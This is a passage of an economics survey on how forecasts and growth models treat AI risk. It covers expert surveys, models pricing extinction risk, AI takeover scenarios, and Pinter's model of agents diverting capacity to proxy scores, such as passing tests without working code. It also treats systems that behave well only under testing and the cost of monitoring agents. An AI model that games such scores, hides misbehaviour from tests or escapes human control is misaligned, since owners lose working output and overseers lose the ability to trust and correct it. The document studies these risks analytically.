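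The researchers use a consistency check that excludes respondents whose curve for rapid progress is too wide to be compatible with their unconditional curve. This removes about 16 percent of economists from the analysis of growth in 2050. Some of them probably contradicted themselves, but a consistent respondent can also fail the check. Suppose someone sees a 14 percent chance of rapid progress and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it happens. Their 10th percentile for rapid progress is −100, but the overall chance of catastrophe is only 1.4 percent, too small to move their unconditional 10th percentile very far. The two bell curves are then incompatible even though the person's beliefs are consistent. The researchers acknowledge that a poor fit could explain some of the exclusions.

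The capping and exclusions leave the headline medians unchanged but affect the study's estimates of how uncertain experts are and what they disagree about.

### Normal growth after a collapse

The long-term growth question covers only the five years from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. Suppose the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year from 2025, loses 60 percent of its output in a disaster in 2035, and then grows by 2.5 percent a year again. A respondent who foresaw all this would correctly answer 2.5 percent. If output was 100 in 2025, it would be about 74 in 2050 instead of 185. Rebuilding might even make growth in those five years faster than without the disaster.

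The instruction to enter −100 percent does not apply, because human economic activity has not ceased and the question still makes sense. It also does not apply if people gradually lose control while factories and data centres keep expanding. A respondent who expected that could enter a very high growth rate.

The researchers estimate that US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion on the unconditional forecast. They assume that the growth rate changes in a straight line from the late 2020s to the late 2040s, which rules out a collapse in between that a question about the level of output in 2050 would have captured.

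### Is the disagreement partly about control?

Cunningham, whose catalogue of forecasts has no column for failure, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's data are evidence against this. In economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2020s, 79 percent of the variation comes from each economist's uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. Another 16 percent comes from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which level AI will reach. For labour force participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for 40 percent and 0.2 percent respectively.

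The researchers interpret the larger figure as disagreement about economics, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new jobs replace old ones. But that figure includes every source of disagreement except the choice of scenario. Suppose two economists both see a 14 percent chance of rapid progress. One expects people to stay in control and growth to reach 5 percent, while the other expects a series of AI-driven attacks on infrastructure and no growth at all. The study would classify this as a disagreement about economic effects.

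The researchers note that two respondents who both imagine rapid progress may picture different mixes of abilities, for instance better software but clumsier robots, which would also look like disagreement about economics. They consider this effect small because respondents' explanations suggest broadly similar pictures. Different assumptions about control could be mistaken for economic disagreement in the same way.

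The explanations suggest that control plays some part, though probably not the main one. Economists wrote most often about productivity, historical growth rates, slow adoption and demographics. But they also frequently raised extreme outcomes under rapid progress in their growth forecasts, and one respondent expected "brittle deployment in complex domains" to hold back the gains, a worry about partial failure.

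The published breakdown cannot show how large that part is, because respondents never gave separate forecasts for AI that stays under control and AI that does not. The treatment of extreme answers also removes much of the evidence that might have substituted for separate forecasts. Researchers could use the question about oversight as a partial test, by checking whether respondents who expect AI to need little supervision also forecast faster growth. That test would cover only the obvious harms the question mentions, so a full answer would require a survey that asks for forecasts with and without control.

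### Other expert panels

The Clark Center Forum, based at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls prominent economists. It has asked its US panel whether AI will substantially raise growth over the next ten years. Panellists agree, disagree or say they are uncertain, rate their confidence, and may add a comment. Eric Maskin of Harvard was uncertain because a very substantial increase might take longer than ten years. Kenneth Judd of Stanford agreed that growth would rise but expected people's dislike of change to slow adoption.

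This format quickly shows where well-known economists stand, but it is less useful for finding out why. One economist might expect a boom delayed by regulation, while another expects either a boom or a disaster. Both could answer "uncertain", and readers could distinguish their views only from their comments.

Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with warnings about human extinction that current and former Anthropic employees made that September. It then turns to risks it describes as hard to ignore whether or not readers take extinction seriously: overvalued shares, too much investment in a few companies, and circular financing. Large technology companies were on course to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and the article introduces a poll question about how worrying this investment boom is. As in the IMF's and OECD's scenarios, "AI risk" here mostly means that investors could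 lose money and that their losses could drag down the economy.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes another Forecasting Research Institute survey, which questions the same people every month for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy experts. In February 2026 it answered a shortened version of the economic survey, with the same three scenarios and questions on growth, labour force participation and wealth.

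The panel's median economist gave the rapid-progress scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The difference could come from who took part or when they answered, since the main survey had begun in October. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress changed less, from 3.3 to 3.0 percent for the late 2020s and from 3.5 to 4.0 percent for the late 2040s.

Computer scientists, who were not a separate group in the main survey, expected more disruption. Under rapid progress, their median forecast was that half of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, and their median low estimate was 41 percent. Yet their median low estimate for growth in the late 2040s was 2.4 percent a year, about the same as recent US growth. The typical computer scientist on the panel therefore expected AI to take over much of people's work, but either saw less than a 10 percent chance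 of weak growth or left that possibility out of the forecast.

None of these growth questions specify whether respondents should assume that AI stays under control. Researchers could ask members of the monthly panel for the probability of a serious AI failure, then compare each member's answer with the growth forecast that member had already given. This would not require another eight-hour questionnaire.

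## Growth models that include a chance of catastrophe

A few growth economists explicitly include catastrophe in their models. Most of them study human extinction and ask how much of that risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Their answers range from about 1 in 100,000 to more than 9 in 10. They differ mainly because the economists place different values on extra consumption and on staying alive, and much less because they disagree about AI.

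### Buying growth with a yearly risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI technology that makes consumption grow quickly for as long as society runs it, but carries a chance of killing everyone each year. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then keep the same consumption forever. Society chooses the number of years, T, that maximizes

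**expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))**

The first part is the probability of surviving T years when the yearly risk is δ. The second is the satisfaction, or utility, people get from today's consumption, c₀, after it has grown at rate g for T years. Being dead counts as zero utility.

One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

**δ × value of a year of life ≤ g**

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

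Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should start. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and society should never start. The break-even risk is 1.67 percent a year. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the example mainly shows how much the decision depends on a difference in risk that nobody can measure.

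A society that starts should also stop at some point, because as people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. In the example, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

### How the shape of utility changes the answer

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. Economists describe this with a number, here called curvature. If curvature is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling. The table uses Jones's equations and a scale on which satisfaction today is 6.

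| Consumption compared with today | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 4 times | 7.39 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

If the utility function has a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth is only a sixth better than life today, so it can't justify a large chance of losing everything. The benefit of more wealth has no upper limit when the curvature is 1.

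With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to today. This value is 6 now and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes 4.5 years at 10 percent growth. With a curvature of 1, the value rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for the value to reach 10.

| Curvature | Years of AI | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
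|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

All three rows use the same technology, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.

The 40-year gamble also shows that expected output can be a poor guide to what people want. A two-thirds chance of consuming 55 times as much, and a one-third chance of consuming nothing, gives an average of about 37 times today's consumption. But for people with a curvature of 2, the expected satisfaction from the gamble is about 4.7, compared with 6 if they never build the technology. A GDP forecast adjusted for the risk of extinction could therefore still show an enormous gain from a gamble that these people would refuse.

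People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. By the same formula, with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent.

Jones then tries a second model, in which extinction can happen only at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If AI raises that to 10 percent, society should accept a one-time risk of up to 35 percent with a curvature just above 1, but only 4.9 percent with a curvature of 2. If AI instead makes consumption infinite overnight, these limits rise to 93 and 7.1 percent. The 7.1 percent limit is so low partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway.

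If the utility function has a curvature of exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a curvature above 1. Rejecting the extreme case on this ground is reasonable, but it means the utility function used to calculate acceptable risk was chosen partly on the basis of a judgement about what risk is acceptable.

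### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

AI that accelerates research might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from the extra years of life, since by Jones's formula a risk of about 26 percent would be acceptable for halving the death rate without any extra growth.

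The ceiling on satisfaction limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. If AI lowers the death rate, people are exchanging one risk of death for another. The effect becomes extreme if society gives more weight to the future. In one case with infinite consumption, that added weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, but lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't.

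Several assumptions favor the gamble. The birth rate stays the same while people live longer, so the population grows faster and total welfare rises with it. When Jones instead fixes the number of births, doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent if future people count as much as present ones. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

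The medical benefits count in favor of dangerous AI only if society can't get them more safely. A narrower system might find the same cures, or a few years of safety research might reduce the risk first. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, but leaves that possibility out of the model. Houlden's blog post on *The AI Dilemma* adds a choice of how long to pause. Houlden later found a coding error, and correcting it makes pausing the better choice in some cases where it wasn't in the original results.

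### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

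**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk of extinction × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the 2023 average of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

For the full model, Jones chooses a central value and a range for each input.

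| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the central values, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time moves this amount to between 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent, if society also cares about one future generation. Jones then draws the inputs at random 10 million times. The best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the draws, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is small or spending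 does little to reduce it.

These shares look too high for the inputs. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs roughly $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The March 2025 draft appears to mix its units. It treats the decade as one period but measures the value of life in years of consumption, so life counts for ten times too much against the spending. Measured in decades of consumption, remaining life is worth 18 instead of 180. With that correction, the optimal spending at the central values is zero. Spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000.

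The argument for spending on safety doesn't depend on those figures. If the initial risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Even with a 1 percent risk, a cheaper programme could be worthwhile. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Whether it would reduce the risk that much depends on how well safety research works, and Jones has no data on that.

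### When aligned AI has to stay aligned

In both of Jones's papers, extinction either happens at a single moment or never does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow for AI that is aligned at first and becomes dangerous decades later. In their best case, AI takes over all the important decisions and its goals match human welfare. Consumption then grows by perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent if people stay in charge and their slower decisions limit growth. The best outcome in this model therefore includes people losing control, and they then depend entirely on alignment because nobody can correct the AI after it takes over.

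Growiec and Prettner describe five ways this could go wrong:

- The AI gives no weight to people and takes the energy and materials they need.
- Its goal leaves out something people can't live without, such as fresh water, so it stops providing it.
- Its goal includes something that kills people, such as a new addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has dangerous side effects, such as pollution or a rising risk of nuclear war, and the AI's fixed goals don't take them into account.
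- The AI stops working after people have come to rely on it for survival.

They don't estimate a separate probability or loss for each of these. Instead, they calculate what happens if extinction comes immediately, at a fixed later date, or through a risk that rises with consumption. Their preferred case uses a curvature of 1.5, 30 percent growth under AI, and a 3 percent annual discount rate on future welfare.

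In that case, society should accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but the table of results shows this is an error in converting a fraction to a percentage.) If extinction were certain eventually, building the technology would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should not build the technology.

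Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to make AI safe. They use a curvature of 1 for this calculation because at higher values people would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything. Removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Even with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance that an aligned AI later kills everyone, the figure is about 25 percent.

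The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because income grows by 30 percent a year. Giving up 87.5 percent of income leaves people with an eighth of what they would otherwise have, but at that growth rate consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice in effect delays their getting rich by about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with the tiny sums that governments and companies spend on AI safety, and conclude that the underinvestment is "colossal". They may be right that spending is too low, but their figures are the most that people would pay to remove the risk. How much they should spend also depends on how much of the risk each dollar removes, and the model has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness term.

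### The value of being alive

Jones uses the same family of utility functions as Growiec and Prettner, but when the curvature is 2, Jones accepts a one-time risk of catastrophe of 4.9 percent, while Growiec and Prettner accept about 0.001 percent. The gap comes mainly from how much better each paper assumes it is to be alive than dead. Different assumptions about growth explain little of it.

Jones bases the value of a year of life on the $10 million that officials use as the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spent $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the curvature of utility is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. If the curvature is 2, it is worth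 about 47,000 years.

The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but replaces their value of life with Jones's.

| Curvature | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

In the preferred case, the acceptable risk rises more than fiftyfold with the same AI and the same curvature. The finding that society should accept almost no risk therefore depends largely on where the model sets the survival minimum. The finding that people would pay a great deal for safety is more robust. With Jones's value of life, removing a 10 percent risk is still worth about 80 percent of consumption at a curvature of 1.

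Jones's value is better supported, because it reflects what Americans and their government pay to reduce ordinary risks of death. But those are small risks to individuals, and they may be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to themselves than to humanity, because when individuals die, others can still have children. If so, the percentages in the right-hand column are too high.

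The curvature of the utility function describes both how people feel about risk and how willing they are to wait for consumption, but someone can be patient without being cautious. Growiec and Prettner recommend a more flexible utility function that separates the two. They add that a few political leaders and company executives with an unusual appetite for risk may decide whether to deploy advanced AI. A model based on an average person's preferences would then predict what happens poorly, even if it is useful as advice.

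### Waiting, learning and pacing

All of these calculations assume that society knows the risk when it decides. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Lensman, instead studies how fast to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. It finds that delay can be best when the harms are at least partly irreversible.

Suppose a technology is worth 5 units a year for 20 years, but has a 10 percent chance of doing permanent damage worth 300 units. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60 units on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of research would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth more, at 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 units. If the damage were reversible and cost only 5 units, adopting now would be worth 89.5 units, which is more than waiting.

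Waiting a year has value only if people learn something from it. Laboratory tests might reveal a flaw in advance, but some dangers could appear only when many firms use a system, and people would then learn more from a limited rollout than from a pause. The argument for waiting would also be weaker if an AI system behaved well during tests and badly afterwards, because good test results would be less informative.

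Waiting can itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each technological advance. For example, a dangerous AI system already in use can cause a disaster at any time, while training a more powerful one adds risk no matter how slowly developers do it.

Suppose a country passes through four advances, each with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and faces another 0.1 percent risk for every month the process takes. The risks add up to 9.8 percent if the process takes 18 months and 11.6 percent if it takes 36. Slowing down makes the country safer only if it uses the extra time to reduce the risk.

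Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can be safer. In their model, the danger rises with consumption but falls as society spends more of its output on safety. People value their lives more as they get richer, so they eventually pay for more protection. The risk can therefore rise for a while and then decline, and faster growth shortens the dangerous period. The argument depends on people buying that protection. Companies racing each other might not, because most of the damage would fall on others.

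*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to current proposals for slowing AI development. In the model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 1 percent a month, and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer.

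The example uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the risk almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all the computing power devoted to it. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the extra year gives the company 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

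Gan's main proposal is to do the safety research first. In the example, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least about 0.7 times as productive as assumed. At 0.7 times, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers receive no value for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received.

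Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the percentages are no more reliable than the judgements behind them. Gan's model also leaves out the rival's behavior. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a different unknown, how society will learn about a technology's dangers. According to Gan, they find that the best guarantee against the worst case is a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives.

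### Why forecasters rarely use these models

Forecasters can't take a probability or a loss from these models and add it to a GDP projection. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, chooses the growth rate in advance and then calculates the highest risk worth accepting, rather than estimating the actual risk. Gan takes the probability from other people's judgements. Most of the models also treat the loss as total, so they don't cover partial failures.

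The results are also hard to summarize. A finance ministry can make little use of an acceptable risk that might be 4 percent or 33 percent, depending on the curvature of the utility function. Growth forecasts avoid this problem because they don't require a judgement about how much satisfaction people get from wealth or how bad human extinction would be.

Many economists have also seen no need to include the risk. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, calls it a "blind spot for growth economics". He observes that most economists, but fewer than 2 percent of AI experts, thought AI would never be able to do all economically essential work. Such doubts are now a weaker explanation for leaving out the risk, since economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took rapid progress seriously and most of them still gave little weight to catastrophe.

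In 2024 Acemoglu published his 0.66 percent productivity forecast, which includes no chance of irreversible harm, and the same year a journal published his work with Lensman on such harm. Separating the two is partly reasonable, because a forecast describes what will happen and the work with Lensman concerns what society should do. But the forecast doesn't account for how society's response to that work would change the outcome. If governments followed its advice to adopt AI slowly, fewer tasks would use AI within ten years, and if they ignored it, the chance of a large loss would be higher.

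Forecasts of very fast growth have the same problem. In Jones's example with a utility curvature of 2, people should stop using AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer. Anyone who projects 10 percent growth for 20 years under the same conditions assumes that people will keep using AI despite an 18 percent chance of extinction over that period, and that they will survive.

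## The economics of partial failure: diverted work, checking, delay and misuse

After a partial failure, firms keep producing, so there is still an economy to measure, unlike in models of extinction. But some of the firms' AI work is useless, people spend time checking the rest, developers sometimes have to stop training, and criminals use AI to do damage. Economists have begun to estimate each of these costs.

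*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a model of a whole economy to study the first cost, useless work. Pinter wrote the paper at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are Pinter's own.

### How an agent divides its capacity

Every firm in the model owns some AI capacity, such as computing power, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses part of the capacity for the firm's work and diverts the rest to raising a proxy score, a measure of apparent success that is worth nothing to the owner. For example, a coding agent might use computing power to pass a test without writing software that works. If the agent tries to fix a bug and fails, that doesn't count as diversion. The owner knows the agent's goal but can't force it to use the capacity as intended.

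Diversion also puts other firms at risk, because an agent doing something unauthorised may break into or disrupt systems that many firms share. Pinter represents this as a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The model uses these symbols:

- X is the total capacity that agents divert.
- q is the chance of a common loss.
- ξ (xi) measures how quickly diversion raises that chance.
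- ρ (rho) is the share of income that survives a common loss.
- m is the share of income that people can expect to keep.

The last of these depends on the others:

**q = 1 − e^(−ξX)**

**m = 1 − q + ρq**

If the chance of a common loss is 10 percent and 80 percent of income would survive it, then m, the expected share of income that people keep, is 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 98 percent.

Each agent then chooses how much capacity to divert, b, to maximise

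**m × profit from useful work + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀)**

The second part is the proxy score. The weight ψ (psi) measures how misaligned the agent is, and b₀ determines how quickly the score levels off as the agent diverts more capacity. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it would raise the score.

The factor m multiplies only the profit. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if an accident next month wipes out the firm's income. A higher risk of such an accident therefore makes useful work less attractive without changing the score. If the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profit, the risk would no longer encourage diversion.

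### How wages and prices restrain diversion

When agents divert more capacity from useful work, workers have less useful AI to work with, and firms want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return some capacity to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

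With the values in the paper's main example, output and wages would each fall by about 4 percent if agents diverted a fifth of their capacity. Before allowing for shared risk, one more unit of useful AI would then be worth about 20 percent more. About 16 percentage points of that increase come from AI becoming scarcer within each firm, and the rest comes from the lower wage. The wage effect is therefore modest, and it comes at workers' expense. It also influences only agents that give some weight to profit.

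More automation can reduce diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that still need people falls from 65 to 55 percent while AI capacity stays the same. Useful AI becomes more valuable because it can do more, so diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Output rises by 5 percent, but wages fall by 11 percent.

### Why low and high diversion can both last

Shared risk works against price discipline. As agents divert more, a common loss becomes more likely, so firms can expect to keep less of their profit and each agent has less reason to do useful work. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. The next table shows Pinter's main example, in which ξ is 5 and a common loss destroys 99 percent of income. The first row is reported in the paper, and the others are calculated from its equations.

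| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Income people can expect to keep, compared with no diversion | 86% | 16% | 1.5% |

In each column, agents divert as much as they expect other agents to. If they instead expect 20 percent to be diverted, they divert only about 17 percent, because useful work still earns a fairly good return at that level of risk. If they then revise their expectations to match, diversion falls towards 3 percent. If they expect 50 percent, they divert about 56 percent, and diversion rises towards 87 percent, where it stops because the remaining useful AI is too valuable to divert. The low and high outcomes are stable in this sense, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. Pinter does not model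 whether or how quickly a real economy would move this way.

A small change in alignment can remove the good outcome. The weight on the proxy score is 0.023 in the example, and above about 0.027 only the high-diversion outcome remains. Returning to the good outcome takes a larger change, because high diversion stays possible until the weight drops below about 0.017. At any weight up to 0.020, however, misaligned agents that expect no diversion divert nothing themselves, because they gain more from useful work than from diversion.

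Such an economy would be hard to forecast, since a single central forecast might describe neither of its stable outcomes. But a loss of 99 percent of income is hardly a partial failure. By the paper's test for a single outcome, with the other values unchanged, a second outcome is possible only if a common loss destroys at least 58 percent of income. With smaller losses, diversion still steadily drains income in this economy, but there is no second outcome in which the economy could become trapped.

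The model also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the shared risk, which may not hold if many firms use the same AI provider. Pinter finds that a single system directing many firms' agents would have an added incentive to divert, because diversion lowers its clients' wage bills. This incentive can be stronger or weaker than the added deterrent, which is that diversion endangers all the clients' profits.

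### When firms invest too much in AI, or too little

An owner deciding how much AI to install accounts for diversion by the firm's own agent but takes wages and shared risk as given. When all firms expand together, wages rise, which weakens price discipline. The additional diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages agents to divert more. In an economy with one industry, these effects all make AI worth less to society than to its owners, as long as the feedback between risk and diversion does not grow without limit.

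In Pinter's example, the last unit of capacity that firms install costs 0.200 in units of welfare but benefits society by only 0.141, and the best amount of AI is about 14 percent less than firms choose.

With two industries, firms can also invest too little. Suppose one industry makes software, another makes devices, and customers need both. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so the agents in that industry have more reason to do useful work. In the paper's example, one industry's agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and the other's divert 0.25 percent. Adding AI to the second industry lowers total diversion, so firms invest too little there and too much in the first.

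Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the proxy score, and extra capacity in the second industry raised welfare in 25 of them. Total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25, so the gain in the other 11 came from production. The result disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other, because scarcity then raises the price much less.

This complicates any tax on AI, because a small charge on capacity raises welfare in the first industry but lowers it in the second. Charging both industries equally still raises welfare, but with a charge of about 10 percent of the cost of adding capacity, the gain is equivalent to only 0.047 percent of consumption.

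### Parameter values from AI models

There are no good measurements of how much capacity AI agents divert, so Pinter asked AI models for estimates. Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 percent of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss. The instructions defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5 percent of output.

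With the models' central answers, between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity is diverted, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. All 12 sets of answers lead to a single, low-diversion outcome. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These answers also allow a comparison, not made in the paper, between losses from rare accidents and losses from wasted capacity. Multiplying each chance of a common loss by the income it would destroy gives an expected loss of 0.01 to 0.24 percent of income a year. The capacity that agents waste lowers output by more, 0.1 to 0.7 percent. At the central values, waste therefore causes the larger loss, and a forecaster could represent most of the total cost by lowering the average saving from AI.

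The exercise is weak evidence that diversion is low. Pinter points out that low diversion was largely an input from the AI models, and that the calculation mainly shows that shared risk adds little to it. The 12 assessments are not independent, because three came from each family of models and all four families learned from much of the same text. Developers may also have trained the models in ways that affect how they describe AI agents.

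The more pessimistic answers give very different results. The AI models also generated 36 scenarios, and the chance of a common loss is about 68 percent in one and 83 percent in another. Pinter then combined values from within one assessment's ranges in a way no AI model had, and found a case with three possible outcomes, like the main example.

### Checking becomes the scarce input

Owners can reduce diversion by checking what their agents do. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this checking, not intelligence, will limit growth. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The paper sorts work by these two costs.

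| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Firms automate and verify the results | Firms are tempted to automate without verifying |
| **Hard to automate** | People do the work, and others can judge it | People do the work by experience that is hard to test |

The dangerous work is work that AI can do faster than people can check. Suppose a law firm's staff can check 400 contracts a week, and an AI system can draft 4,000. The firm can send out only the 400 it has checked and gain nothing from the system's extra speed, or it can send out all 4,000, with 3,600 unread, and multiply its measured output by ten. If it sends them all, the firm collects the fees now, while much of the cost of a bad clause falls on clients years later. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality and warn of a "Hollow Economy", where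 recorded output grows rapidly while less and less of it is what people wanted.

They also observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. If those products succeeded because their output was quick to check, the time savings that economists measured in early uses may be a poor guide to the savings on tasks that take days to check.

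The supply of checkers can also shrink, both because junior jobs disappear and because firms ask their experts to write down what they know, which becomes training data for the systems that replace them. The argument is theoretical, and it may underestimate how much checking can be automated. For instance, a program can test whether code runs without taking up anyone's time. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools help but warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence.

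The cost of checking AI's work depends heavily on whether software or a person does it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If a task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 in computing when AI does, monitoring adds $2 and the saving falls from $90 to $88. Automated monitoring would therefore barely change a productivity forecast, provided it was enough. If a person also has to spend a quarter of the original time checking the result, that adds $25, more than a quarter of the original saving, and leaves $63.

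More checking reduces diversion but does not always make society better off. In an extension of the model, Pinter lets owners pay for verification that lowers the agent's weight on the proxy score. When all firms verify more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable, so diversion falls by less than each owner expected. Firms would buy slightly too much verification if they shared no risk, but when they do share risk, one firm's verification also protects the others, and firms could buy either too much or too little.

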